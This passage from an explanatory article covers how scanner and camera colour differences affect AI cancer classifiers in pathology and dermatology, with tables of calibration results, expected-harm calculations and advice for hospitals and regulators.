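Physical calibration avoids this by measuring the scanner directly instead of estimating the correction from the patient's image. Ji and colleagues scanned a glass slide with patches of known colour on each of the four scanners and used the readings to correct the biopsy images. They compared this calibration with two normalisation methods: Macenko, which estimates the colours of the two stains, and CycleGAN, a network that redraws images in the style of another scanner. They retrained the cancer system for each method. The table gives its agreement with pathologists on cancer grade, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two pathologists typically reach 0.5 to 0.7 with each other.

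| Hospital | No correction | Calibration slide | Macenko | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Aarhus | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Stavanger | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Only the calibration slide improved grading at all three hospitals, though the gain in Aarhus was well within the margin of error. In Stavanger it raised sensitivity from 51.8% to 90.4%. Macenko normalisation made grading there much worse. CycleGAN did as well as the calibration slide in Stavanger, where it had 368 slides to learn from, but did poorly in Aarhus, where it had 30. Networks of this kind can also add false tissue structures to an image or alter real ones.

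The calibration slide corrects for differences between scanners but not for differences in staining. At two sites, more than a year passed between scanning the slide and scanning the biopsies, so regular calibration might work better. One member of the team works for the company that makes the slide, so an independent repeat of the study would be worthwhile.

A grey card can correct the colours in skin photographs. When Dugonik and colleagues photographed a melanoma with a phone, the surrounding skin looked brownish-green in automatic mode but natural once they set the white balance from a neutral grey reference. They also placed a grey sheet at the edge of the dermatoscope's glass so that software could correct each photograph later. Nobody has yet set an official tolerance for colour error in skin imaging, although dentistry has adopted one.

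### From a measured effect to expected harm

To turn the result of an intervention test into expected harm, a hospital needs to know how often the cue will be present. The classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 0.886 on melanomas without a coloured patch and 0.191 after they inserted one. If a share q of melanomas has a patch beside it, then:

- Overall sensitivity = (1 − q) × 0.886 + q × 0.191 = 0.886 − 0.695 × q

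| Melanomas with a patch | Overall sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 melanomas | Extra missed because of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 114 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 121 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 184 | 70 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 462 | 348 |

The 0.191 comes from 361 images, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.15 and 0.24. If patches appear beside 10% of melanomas, the number of extra missed cancers varies only between 65 and 73 across that range. Uncertainty about how common patches are affects the estimate far more, because a clinic that never uses them would have no extra missed cancers.

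A weaker effect can do more damage if it touches every image. In Stavanger, where every slide went through the same scanner, the uncalibrated system's sensitivity was 0.386 lower than the calibrated one's. It therefore missed 386 more of every 1,000 cancerous slides, over five times the harm that patches do when they appear beside one melanoma in ten.

For a whole clinic, the calculation should include false alarms. With N lesions, a share p of them melanomas, the expected changes are:

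- Extra missed melanomas = N × p × (share of melanomas with the cue) × (drop in sensitivity)
- Extra false alarms = N × (1 − p) × (share of harmless lesions with the cue) × (drop in specificity)

If 2% of 1,000 lesions are melanomas and 10% of those melanomas have a patch, the classifier misses on average 1.4 more melanomas than it would if none had a patch. If 10% of the harmless lesions have ink beside them, and ink lowers specificity by an assumed 20 percentage points, the classifier raises about 20 more false alarms. The share of melanomas with a patch and the share of harmless lesions with ink need separate estimates because doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than others.

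These figures describe the classifier's errors, some of which a doctor may catch. If doctors independently found half of the melanomas the classifier missed because of patches, the 70 in the table would fall to 35. They may catch fewer when they trust the tool. Pham and colleagues warn that a confident wrong answer can lead a doctor to abandon a correct first impression.

### Whether doctors need to see an explanation

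There is little research on showing heatmaps to doctors. Pham and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 37 studies applying explanation methods to skin-cancer images, but only three measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence. In the test of dog-breed classifiers on 200 people, heatmaps made participants only moderately more cautious about a faulty classifier. Žigutytė and colleagues warn that heatmaps can also have the opposite effect, leading people to overrate a model when its heatmap confirms what they expected.

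A classifier could reasonably earn trust without explanations, since medicine uses some treatments that work in trials before anyone knows how they work. In PROVE-AI, dermatologists became better at telling melanomas from other lesions after they saw the classifier's score. A 2024 meta-analysis covering 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, also cited by Pham and colleagues, found that algorithmic support improved sensitivity and specificity, most of all for doctors who weren't dermatologists.

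The audit by DeGrave and colleagues gives this case some support. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma best matched the dermatologists' judgements of which image looked more malignant, but others were more accurate, so a classifier whose judgements resemble a doctor's isn't necessarily better.

A trial validates a classifier only for the patients, cameras and scanners it included. PROVE-AI's classifier had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%, but 96% of the participants were White. All five classifiers in the audit responded to darker surrounding skin, so a good result in that population is weak evidence of how well a classifier works for patients with dark skin. In a 2019 skin-imaging competition, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect the variety of images seen in clinics.

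Hospitals cannot run a new trial after every phone update or scanner repair. An audit that changes one colour property at a time can show which of these changes are likely to affect a classifier's results and therefore require new validation, so developers and hospitals have good reason to investigate which image features a classifier uses. This is a much weaker reason to show a doctor a heatmap during an appointment, and doctors should not treat heatmaps as a second opinion until studies show that they improve diagnoses.

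### What to ask for

Clinicians mainly need to know when to disregard the tool. The supplier should state which cameras, lighting and skin tones the validation covered, and how ink, plasters, rulers and coloured patches affect the score. Staff can then photograph a lesion before marking it. If a result seems wrong, they can retake the photograph in the same light, then again with the white balance corrected, as with the paired photographs of leaves. They have reason to ignore the tool for that lesion if its answer changes, though a consistent answer doesn't rule out cancer.

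The Stavanger result shows that an AUROC is not enough, so hospitals should ask for sensitivity and specificity measured on images from their own equipment, at the threshold they will use. Hospitals should also count how often known cues occur in their own images and include those counts in the harm calculation. After a change of scanner, stain supplier or camera software, staff can rerun a fixed set of cases with known diagnoses and compare the scores.

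A hospital that wants to check whether a classifier performs differently across skin tones should measure patients' skin tone in person rather than estimate it from photographs. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) found that colours extracted from dermoscopic images correlated poorly with colorimeter measurements taken on the patient.

Regulators already have powers that cover much of this. According to Pham and colleagues, the United States regulates AI systems that provide diagnostic information as medical devices, and sets requirements for evidence before sale and for managing later changes. In the European Union, the medical-device rules and the AI Act may both apply, depending on the system's purpose and risk. Borra and colleagues describe transparency, documentation and human oversight as common themes in American and European rules.

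Ji and colleagues report that, under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on slide scanners, a calibration slide should have measurable colour patches that absorb light much as stained tissue does. Regulators could similarly require manufacturers to report how much a classifier's scores change across the range of colours that approved cameras and scanners produce. A manufacturer's plan for managing changes could then specify the largest colour shift allowed before the classifier needs revalidation.

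Phone apps need the strictest version of these requirements, because a doctor may never see the photograph and the user chooses the lighting. Pham and colleagues cite a 2026 European review which found that dermatology apps are widely available but often lack strong clinical validation or a clear regulatory status. They want such apps to report failed photographs, false reassurance and the time until a patient sees a clinician, as well as accuracy. An app could also refuse photographs whose colours fall outside the range the app was tested on, if its developer checks that the rule doesn't reject photographs of dark skin more often than those of light skin.
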